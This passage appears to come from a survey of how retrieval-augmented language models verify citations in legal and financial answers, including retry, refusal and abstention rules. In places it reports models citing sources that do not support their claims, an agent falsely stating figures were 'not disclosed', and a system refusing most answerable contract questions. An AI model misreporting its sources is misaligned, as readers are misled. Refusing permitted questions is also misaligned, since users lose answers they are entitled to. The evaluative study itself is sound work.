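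These results don't fit together well. Correcting 38.7% of the answers rejected in the first round should have raised overall accuracy by about 10.7 points, or 10 after subtracting the loss from wrong rejections, but accuracy rose only 5.3 points between one round and three. The 38.7% figure may therefore overstate what the extra rounds achieved.

Much of the gain seems to come from the searching itself. Three rounds of searching raised the share of necessary passages found from 69.7% to 82.3%, while removing the verifier from the full system lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system that makes up to three searches for missing evidence, drafts an answer, and then revises any unsupported claims. It did much better than the same small model without the loop, but the study didn't test a version with retrieval and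 no verifier, so its results can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of verification.

A new search also depends on the verifier detecting an error. Another question was what share of a company's segment revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region. The system found the region's revenue of $1,283 million but divided it by $4,892 million instead of the correct total of $4,731 million, which gave 26.2% instead of 27.1%. Both totals looked plausible, so the verifier accepted the answer and the system never searched for the correct total.

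### Searching for legal sources before and after drafting

Yuan and Wang's L-MARS runs most of the loop before writing the answer. A judging model reads the search results and decides whether they contain a legal rule that addresses the question. If not, it writes a better search query, and the system searches again, up to three times in all. The model drafts an answer only after this search process ends.

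Yuan and Wang tested this on 100 bar exam questions. They compared it with a version with no retrieval, one with a single search, and one that does more of its searching after the draft and replaces broken links. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the citations. F1 here combines the strict citation precision and recall defined earlier.

| Version | Correct answers | Citation F1 | Claims supported | Cited source doesn't support claim | No citation |
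|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 74% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| One search | 71% | 0.13 | 10.9% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| Repeated search before drafting | 76% | 0.25 | 23.7% | 54.1% | 13.2% |
| Link repair after drafting | 69% | 0.29 | 23.4% | 36.5% | 36.6% |

Repeated searching nearly doubled F1 and cut the share of uncited claims from 34% to 13%. But more than half of the claims still cited a source that didn't support them. One reason may be that the published prompt tells the model to use its own legal knowledge together with the sources. The model can then easily make a claim from memory and cite a source that merely covers the same subject.

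The loop had little effect on whether the answers were correct. With only 100 questions, the differences in the table could be due to chance. On a larger set of 594 questions, GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 55.2% without retrieval and 55.9% or 54.4% with L-MARS, depending on the search service. Bar exam questions mainly test how to apply a rule, so finding a better source for the rule may not change the answer.

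Link repair after drafting reduced the share of claims with unreachable sources from 2.4% to 0.9%, though the problem was small to begin with. When the system couldn't find a replacement, it removed the citation, and the share of uncited claims rose back to 37%. The gain in F1 over repeated searching was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.11, so link repair may not improve F1.

The link-repair version also chose its new search according to the fault. For example, it looked for official websites when a link seemed invented and added dates when a source was out of date. Replacing these fault-specific searches with one general search lowered F1 only from 0.287 to 0.286. Distinguishing between faults is still useful for choosing a repair, but it didn't produce better searches in this test.

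Repeated searching doesn't help when the first search is good enough. On 50 questions about recent changes in the law, a single search gave an F1 of 0.75 and repeated searching gave 0.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All the citation scores depend on a verifier that agreed only weakly with a human reader. A person labelled 65 claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 on whether a claim was supported, and 0.22 when partial support was a separate category. Yuan and Wang had set a minimum of 0.55 in advance.

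Much of the disagreement was about whether a web page could be opened. The human couldn't open 15 of 20 pages that the verifier had reached. Agreement rose to 0.52 on the 35 claims where neither reported an unreachable page, still below the minimum. The same verifier scored every version of the system, so the improvement from repeated searching is probably real, but the true share of supported claims could be well above or below 24%.

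## Deciding when to accept, retry or refuse

A verifier judges single claims, but the system has to decide what to do with the whole answer. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of good claims, its errors are independent, and the system accepts an answer only if every claim passes. The chance that a perfect answer with ten claims gets through is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$$

The system would rewrite or refuse the other 65%, although nothing was wrong with them.

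A looser rule has the opposite problem. This table compares two rules for a ten-claim answer, assuming the same verifier also passes 10% of bad claims.

| Rule | Perfect answer accepted | Answer with one bad claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims must pass | 35% | 4% |
| At least eight must pass | 93% | 79% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both rows, so the rule alone determines whether the system rejects most good answers or accepts most flawed ones. If the verifier's errors cluster, perfect answers will pass more than 35% of the time, but long answers will still fail too often.

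### GANDR accepts answers on their form

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal question-answering system whose acceptance rule does not depend on its verifier. One language model serves as both drafter and critic. The drafter receives a question and eight retrieved passages, then writes five labelled blocks: the conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation of the rule, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Its instructions require a citation for every claim in the explanation and application.

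The critic runs in a separate conversation. It receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning, so it has roughly what a human reviewer would have. One of its tools labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, and another scores the presentation. A third, a simple text-matching program, checks that the five blocks appear in order and that neither conclusion is empty.

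The system accepts or rejects a draft based only on the text-matching program's check of its structure. If the draft passes, the system attaches the critic's verdicts for the reader. If it fails, the drafter tries again with the critic's instructions, for up to three rounds in all. If the third draft also fails, the system returns it marked as failed.

Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. All six used the same open model and the same citation instructions. Another LLM judged whether each answer reached the right conclusion. Strict accuracy also required at least one citation, and every citation had to point to a retrieved passage.

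| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% |
| Five-block prompt with a self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Plain prompt with better retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% |
| Self-correction in one conversation | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% |

"Strict" doesn't mean that the cited passages support the claims. In one example, the question was whether a contract dealt with ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer was no, and it cited a clause about revenue sharing. The critic marked the claim unsupported, but the system accepted the answer because its structure was right. The critic was correct that the clause didn't support the claim, but the claim may still have been true, since no single clause can show that a contract omits a topic.

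Some of the differences in strict accuracy come only from citation formatting. When Qian and colleagues rescored the answers without penalizing badly formatted citations, accuracy rose to 56.2% for the plain prompt and 60.0% for the version with better retrieval. The two systems with extra agents or self-correction reached only 34.6% and 38.4%, because many of their citations matched no retrieved passage.

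Rewriting didn't produce GANDR's lead. Qian and colleagues ran each question five times, and the system accepted the first draft in 912 of 925 runs (98.6%). The other 13 runs failed after using all their rounds, so rewriting never turned a failed draft into an accepted one. Qian and colleagues don't credit the audit with any gain in accuracy.

The strongest competing method used the same drafting prompt plus six lines of self-checking instructions, which may have made its answers worse. GANDR got 21 more questions right than this method overall, but 11 of those were among the 20 questions on employment law. With three other models, GANDR's lead shrank from 11.3 points to between 3.2 and 6.5.

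An earlier version of GANDR used the verifier as a gate, accepting an answer only if at least 95% of its claims passed. Restoring that rule cut strict accuracy from 70.8% to 48.1%. An answer with fewer than 20 claims can meet the 95% threshold only if every claim passes, and GANDR's answers averaged five to nine claims on the two models for which Qian and colleagues give a count. Only 3.6% of runs passed in the first round, and 92.7% ended in failure. The scoring used the last draft even when a run had failed, so accuracy fell because of rewrites that were worse than the original drafts.

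The critic's verdicts are more useful as warnings than as triggers for a rewrite. Qian and colleagues compared them with the labels of two law-trained annotators on 131 claims where the annotators agreed. The annotators also questioned about 80% of the claims the critic flagged, and the critic flagged 88% of the claims they questioned. It chose the same label as the annotators, out of four, only 46% of the time. A lawyer can use flags this accurate to decide where to look first, but the 95% rule showed that forcing a rewrite because of them can do more harm than good.

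### When another round makes an answer worse

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, worked out when a rewrite is worth attempting. Let $b$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $\alpha$ the chance that a rewrite fixes a wrong answer, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected gain from one more round is

$$G=(1-b)\alpha-b\beta$$

which is positive only when $b$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If rewriting fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, the limit is 0.8. Rewriting an answer that has a 70% chance of being right then adds five percentage points to that chance, while rewriting one with a 90% chance takes five away.

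The verifier's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A better verifier gives a better estimate of $b$, but it doesn't make the rewriting safer.

Wu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. In a favourable setting, five compulsory rounds of rewriting raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a stress test with an unsuitable prompt, five rounds cut it from 70.0% to 11.6%. Stopping once the estimated gain reached zero gave 72.2%, with fewer than one rewrite per answer on average. The small improvement over never rewriting could be due to chance.

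They also tried a simpler safeguard, which keeps the earlier answer unless the new one is clearly better. The verifier judges each version eight times, and the new version replaces the old one only if it is accepted at least five more times. With a verifier barely better than chance, 79.3% of answers were correct under this rule, compared with 80.3% without rewriting and 5.7% after five compulsory rounds of rewriting. The 95% version of GANDR always returned its latest draft, so a rule like this might have prevented much of the damage.

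Most systems set a low limit on the number of attempts. *A2RAG* (2026) typically allows two or three, with a new search query each time, and Shu and colleagues' financial system gained almost nothing after three. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) makes the limit depend on the evidence. It searches again only if another search seems likely to make the evidence sufficient, and it refuses only when the evidence is inadequate and no further search looks useful.

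### CiteGuard-RAG retries once

Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, allow a single retry:

1. The system retrieves passages. If they are insufficient, it refuses to answer.
2. The model drafts an answer from the passages and cites them.
3. A validator checks every sentence.
4. If every sentence passes, the system delivers the answer.
5. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, using the validator's feedback and a stricter prompt.
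6. The validator checks the new answer. The system delivers it if it passes and refuses if it fails.

A sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and either at least 10% of its words appear in that passage or its embedding similarity to the passage is at least 0.40. Both thresholds are very low. For example, "A tenant may never withhold rent" shares five of its six words with the statute in the earlier tenancy example, so it would pass if it cited that statute, even though the statute allows tenants to withhold rent.

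Barua and colleagues tested the system on housing law, on privacy policies (PrivacyQA) and on clauses in commercial contracts (CUAD).

| Result | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Correct | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 3.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Answers with unsupported claims | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

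The CUAD score mostly reflects correct refusals, not correct answers. The percentages fit a set of 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions. On that split, the system handled 27 questions correctly, only two more than a program that refused every question. It correctly refused 23 of the unanswerable questions but answered only four of the answerable ones correctly and refused 14 others.

The zeros in the last row are also weak evidence because, as with VeriCite, the system had already filtered its answers by the same definition of support. Errors appeared in 22% of PrivacyQA responses and 26% of CUAD responses under a broader measure, which compared the answers with each benchmark's own criteria. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that the zero for housing law doesn't rule out legal or factual errors.

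Accuracy on housing law was 98.3% with the validator on and 8.7% with it off, a gap the paper also presents as evidence that validation matters. But the system regenerated only 0.9% of its answers, so the validator must have accepted nearly all the first drafts. Switching it off should have left those drafts unchanged, so the version without validation probably differed in some other way, such as its instructions for citing sources.

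### A threshold that catches a chosen share of errors

CiteGuard-RAG's thresholds came from pilot runs, so they give no guarantee about how many bad citations get through. Goo and colleagues designed a guard that has such a guarantee. It sets its threshold from human labels using conformal prediction, a statistical method.

They start with $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, called the calibration set. The verifier scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and they sort the scores from lowest to highest. They then choose a tolerance $\alpha$, which here means the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. The threshold $\tau$ is the $k$th smallest score:

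$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The guard flags every citation that scores $\tau$ or less. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerance of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score.

The proof uses the rank of a new unsupported citation's score among the scores of the 99 in the calibration set. If the new citation is of the same kind as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. A score in the lowest 90 places is no higher than the threshold, so the guard catches the new citation with a probability of at least 90%.

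This works even with a poor verifier, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many good citations the guard flags, and with a poor verifier it will flag many more of them. The method also needs a minimum number of cases. With a tolerance of 10% and fewer than nine cases, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the guard would have to flag everything.

The guarantee can fail on a new kind of document, because the new citations may be harder to judge than those in the calibration set. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on scientific papers, pairing claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. They then tested the guard on passages that were on topic but that people had judged not to support the claim. The average score was 0.50, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37%. Raising the threshold to 0.83 brought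 the catch rate back to 90%, but the guard would then flag about 46% of the citations in real answers.

The same could easily happen in law. A threshold calibrated on unrelated opinions would probably miss a citation like *Anthony*, which vacated a role enhancement, but on a different ground.

Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that will use the guard. But labelling only flagged citations would bias the threshold, because unsupported citations that scored above the old threshold would never enter the new calibration set. The new threshold could therefore never be higher than the old one. A random sample avoids this bias but takes much more work. If 3% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 unsupported ones means labelling about 3,300 citations.

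Before leaving a flagged citation for a person to review, the guard tries re-attribution: it looks for a better source among the other retrieved passages. A word-matching program picks the most likely passage, and the verifier checks it. If the passage passes, the guard moves the citation to it and leaves the sentence unchanged. In one case, the claim was that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage mentioned only that some models learn from sensitive data, but another passage described such an attack, so the guard cited that one instead.

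Word matching is less reliable when the claim and its source use different words. On the quarter of test cases with the least shared wording, it ranked the right passage first 30% of the time, compared with 53% for the best language model. In real answers, most flagged claims had no supporting passage among those retrieved. The guard marks the citations for those claims as unverified.

### Withholding a claim instead of the answer

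Refusing a whole answer because one claim failed also discards the good claims. With the 90% verifier and a perfect ten-claim answer, a system that withholds only failed claims delivers nine good claims on average, while one that refuses the whole answer delivers 3.5, because all ten claims pass only 35% of the time.

*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial system that can withhold individual claims. The system breaks each question into up to eight claims and looks for evidence in text, tables and charts. How closely it examines a claim depends on the kinds of evidence it finds. For a numerical claim, a table cell counts 0.55, a calculated value 0.30, text 0.10 and a chart 0.05. If the total is at least 0.75, the claim goes straight to a final audit.

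Otherwise, one agent drafts the claim and another attacks it, with up to two rounds of rebuttal. The system also checks that the draft matches the evidence and allows one repair. In the final audit, an LLM judge must find, with a confidence of at least 0.5, that the evidence implies the claim. If a claim fails, the system reports in the answer that the evidence for it is insufficient. The system refuses to answer only if every claim fails.

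Claims about causes get less scrutiny because a single passage of text counts 0.75 for them. For example, a claim about what drove inflation can skip the debate if one sentence in a report supports it. Faria and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Faria and colleagues tested CLAIR-Fin on 500 questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. An LLM graded 59.2% of the responses as correct, 23.6% as partly correct and 11.8% as incorrect. The remaining 5.4% were refusals. When they removed the debate, the share of correct answers fell to 52.4% and refusals rose to 10.4%.

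The final audit can only withhold claims, so it is puzzling that removing it raised refusals from 5.4% to 6.5%. It is also puzzling that only 78.3% of published claims passed a check of whether the evidence implied them, since the audit should have blocked any claim that failed such a check. The system rewords claims when it assembles the final answer, which may have caused some of these failures.

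Withholding a claim is dangerous when another claim depends on it. In the tenancy example, a system that wrongly withheld the exception would publish the rule alone. A system that answers legal questions should treat a rule and its exceptions as a unit and withhold them together.

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for withholding claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that removes low-scoring claims so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. An empty answer counts as true. When this share was set high, the method often left answers that were empty or said too little to be useful.

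The guarantee also failed when Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

### Trading errors for coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of refusing, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Refusing more questions usually lowers the risk, but it also loses correct answers. *FinExam-10K* (2026) measured this on 1,199 finance questions, about half of which lacked information needed to answer them. The model got 57.55% right when it answered every question, but when it answered only the 23.7% that a detector classified as complete, it got 85.92% of those right.

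Those percentages mean the model avoided about 469 wrong answers and lost about 446 right ones. The detector had wrongly flagged 53.3% of the answerable questions.

Systems differ in how many right answers they lose to avoid wrong ones. One version of the method in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) refused 12.3% of questions and cut wrong answers by about a third. But the model had originally answered only 31.3% of the refused questions incorrectly, so the method lost about two right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

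*MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, did much better with one model. Coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%, and the error rate among answers fell from 51.8% to 10.4%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 7, while right answers rose from about 41 to 56. Refusals alone can't add right answers, so the system must also have improved the model's answers.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage because any system can look more accurate by refusing more often. FinVerify's higher precision, for example, may be partly due to its frequent abstentions.

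The right coverage depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. If it is 20 times as bad, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below one in 20. An analyst who can check a figure in seconds could accept a higher risk than a lawyer about to file a brief. Both would need a reliable estimate of the chance of error, which can be hard to get. CLAIR-Fin gives each claim that passes its audit a risk score, but the score's correlation with correctness was only −0.07, where −1 would be ideal and 0 would be useless.

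## What a fully supported answer can still get wrong

An answer can pass every check described so far and still mislead its reader. The cited passages may support every claim but come from poor sources, or the answer may leave out the exception that decides the case. A long document can also contain an error even when almost all of its claims are right, and readers who see citations may never look for it.

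### Unsuitable sources

A blog post about tenants' rights can support a claim about the law word for word, and a verifier that compares only the two texts will accept the claim. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems cite such sources in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five companies, all with web search. GPT-4o mini then judged the 761,495 citations whose pages a program could collect and read.

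The term "verified misguidance" refers to a citation that leads to a real page but still misleads. In 5.1% of citations, the page had the wrong purpose, such as an advertisement cited for a fact. More often, the answer didn't match the page. The judge used a five-level scale to rate how well they matched.

| Score | Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
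| 4 | Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content, but in a different context | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The claim isn't in the page | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues count scores of 1 and 2 as failures, which gives a failure rate of 30.6%. A contradicted claim scores 3, so it doesn't count as a failure, although it may be the most harmful kind of error. An answer that dropped a legal exception would probably score 4 and also wouldn't count. A lawyer would do better to count every score below 5 as a failure, which raises the rate to 38.8%.

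The third fault is an unsuitable type of publisher. A fixed table gives a score to each combination of subject and publisher type. A blog, for example, gets 1 for law, 2 for finance and 4 for everyday matters. Scores of 1 and 2 again count as failures. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law or finance and 21.1% for pages on other subjects.

Part of that near-doubling comes from the scoring table. No type of publisher scores below 3 for everyday matters, shopping and travel, or social and professional life, so a citation on those subjects can't fail. Leaving those subjects out raises the 21.1% to about 31%. The table also scores some legal sources harshly. Company pages get a 2 for law, so a law firm's accurate guide to a statute would fail.

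Models that chose better sources tended to represent them less accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable publishers, but 42.3% failed the check against the cited page. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Some of the difference in the second figure may come from the method, because the program used the two sentences before each citation marker for GPT-5 and text blocks supplied by Anthropic's software for Claude.

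Better reasoning doesn't seem to improve the choice of sources. Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer mismatches than its standard model (18.0% versus 34.1%), but about 30% of each model's citations were to unsuitable publishers. The fix therefore belongs in the search step. Seo and colleagues propose filtering publishers by type for high-stakes subjects, but they haven't tested this.

Even a legal or financial system that searches only statutes, court opinions and company filings may rely on the wrong source. A court may have overruled a cited opinion, or a cited passage may come from a dissent, which can support a claim that the majority rejected. Each passage therefore needs a label with its court, its date and the part of the opinion it comes from.

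### Missing exceptions and contrary authority

A claim-by-claim check tests only the claims an answer contains, so it doesn't catch an exception the answer leaves out. The exceptions in the tenancy and Canadian embassy examples could both be omitted without causing any check to fail.

An answer can omit contrary authority in the same way. It may accurately describe three decisions that favour a client and leave out a fourth, from a higher court, that goes the other way. In most US states, ethics rules require a lawyer to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the lawyer knows of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it. A lawyer who relies on the answer may never learn that the fourth decision exists.

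A verifier can catch an omission only when the answer makes a claim about the missing information. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a memo about Home Depot. The memo reported in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", but the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The verifier could refute that claim, but it would have had nothing to refute if the memo had left the figure out without comment.

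The agent that wrote this memo, Codex, made 132 false statements of this kind, about a third of its detected errors. The agents had instructions to report missing information as "not disclosed" instead of guessing. Of the three other agents in the study, one made two such statements and the other two made none.

Researchers have measured omissions in legal answers much less than unsupported claims. LegalCiteTrust comes closest to measuring omissions by scoring how much legal authority a report supplies. The system with the most trustworthy citations came last on that score.

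To find omissions, a system has to start from the sources and work out what the answer should contain. For a statute, it can read the whole section, the definitions and any provisions the section refers to, then list the conditions and exceptions. Each one should either appear in the answer or clearly not apply. For case law, it can run a second search for cases that support the opposite conclusion and use a citator to find later decisions that conflict with the cited cases.

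The list will still lack any authority the search missed. People testing a system can write their own list of expected points, but no such list exists for a client's new question. The answer should therefore state which collection the system searched and up to what date, so that a lawyer knows what is left to check.

### Answers from memory with citations attached

An LLM may answer from its training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose passage also influenced what the model wrote. This is a stricter sense of faithfulness than agreement between an answer and its sources. If a model answered from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cited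 a passage containing that fact, the citation would be correct but not faithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. The model first answered a question using five passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

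The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is only the share of planted passages of one kind that the model cited. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken an answer from the right passage and cited the planted one as well. It does show that matching words can attract a citation. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced the parts of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that produce citations and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same names appeared.

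In a more direct test, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026, *Cited but Unused*) replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that gave the original had used its memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims.

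The rates depend on how far the date moved. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, drew 8.5% of its claims from memory when the date moved by two to five years, and 17.6% when it moved by 120 or more. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the altered number, added the real one and flagged the source as apparently wrong. An analyst would want the same response to a misprint in a filing.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model could not tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This reasoning fits ordinary use well but not this experiment, because the altered passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the other cited claims did. Searching for the number would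 have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result mainly shows that the entailment model was weak.

A reader who only needs evidence for a claim may not care where the claim came from. Lawyers often remember a rule and look up the authority afterwards, which doesn't weaken the authority. If the model's memory is out of date, a current passage will contradict the claim, and an ordinary support check should catch the contradiction.

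An answer's origin matters more when the evidence leaves room for judgement. A model that already has an answer may cite only the evidence that agrees with it, which is another way to miss contrary authority. Origin also matters to a firm whose answers must follow new documents, for example after a company restates its revenue. The firm can alter figures in test documents and see whether its system's answers change.

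There is not yet a reliable way to tell whether a claim in a single answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The best signals that Abbas and colleagues tried compare the model's predictions with and without the passages. When they used one of these signals to flag claims from memory, fewer than half of the flagged claims actually came from memory. The signals mostly detect whether the model could have produced a claim without the passages, but even when it could have, the claim often comes from the passages.

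### Small error rates in long documents

Small chances of error add up across claims, as they do across rewrites. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-claim answer has a 40% chance of at least one error, and a fifty-claim answer has a 92% chance.

Luo and colleagues measured this effect in investment memos. Four AI agents each wrote 360 memos of 900 to 1,200 words, covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. The agents used only official documents such as filings and earnings releases. A program split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if evidence for the right company, period and measure contradicted it.

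The fourth column below makes the same calculation from each agent's error rate and average number of claims.

| Agent and model | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, measured | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
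| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

Fewer than one claim in fifty was refuted, but roughly four memos in ten contained at least one refuted claim. Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of affected memos, because its errors clustered in the same memos. It wrote 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, while each of the others wrote at most one such memo.

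These figures could be too high or too low. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 refutations, so some of the affected memos may contain no error. But the program left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved, and those don't count as errors. The paper also leaves the audit results for "verified" claims blank, so readers can't tell how many errors the program missed. The figures don't measure how serious the errors are either, since one wrong detail affects a memo's status as much as a wrong profit figure.

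Some errors show up when a checker compares claims with each other. In its section on the latest quarter, the Home Depot memo gives total net sales of $39.7 billion and building materials sales of $52.8 billion. Sales in one category can't exceed the company's total, so the second figure is presumably for the full year. A verifier that ignored the period could match both figures to the source. A rule that no part may exceed its total would catch the mistake.

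Raising accuracy claim by claim is a slow way to make whole documents reliable. To keep the chance of any error in a document of $n$ claims below $q$, the error rate per claim must be no higher than

$$p=1-(1-q)^{1/n}$$

To keep the chance of at least one error across fifty claims to 5%, the error rate per claim must be about 0.1%, less than a tenth of the rates in the memo study. Deleting claims also lowers the chance of an error, but it creates omissions. It is more practical to identify the few claims the decision depends on and have a person check them all. Luo and colleagues also recommend reporting the error rate per claim, the share of documents with errors and the number of errors in each.

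### Whether readers open the citations

Citations protect a reader only if someone checks them, but they can increase trust even when no one does. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though this may be partly because sceptical people check more.

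People often leave sources unopened even when their task is to judge accuracy. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. The students checked references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The questions covered general subjects, such as why leaves change colour, so a lawyer with a filing deadline might behave differently.

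Neither study shows that citations make people check less, because Ding and colleagues' main finding is about trust, and Ouyang and Narechania did not compare against answers without references. Checking does help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong answers.

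Expressing doubt in an answer may encourage users to check its source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. The pilot had only six participants, so its result only justifies running a larger test. If a system attached the phrase to every answer, users would probably learn to ignore it.

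The form of the evidence matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an AI explanation of the answer.

People checked answers faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. The explanations were also quick to use, but people who had them missed more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may be the safest choice. The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An explanation that points out a conflict, like those the analysts in *FinGround*'s pilot valued, may be much less misleading.

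### The cost of human checking

An AI draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing the document from scratch. Luo and colleagues estimate that drafting 360 memos with GPT-5.5 cost about $543, or $1.51 each. The main expense is the reviewer's time, which is roughly the number of claims multiplied by the time needed to check each one.

An analyst can check a memo with 63 claims, the average for Codex, in about half an hour if every citation leads to a table cell that takes 30 seconds to check. If the citations instead lead to passages that take ten minutes each to read, checking takes more than ten hours, and the analyst might have written the memo faster unaided. More precise citations can therefore save far more money than cheaper drafting.

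A verifier can further reduce the reviewer's work by putting contradicted claims first, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims will miss any errors the verifier missed. Some products leave all the checking to the reviewer. According to Luo and colleagues, Anthropic's published example agents for financial services mark their drafts as "staged for human sign-off" but don't systematically check each claim against its source.
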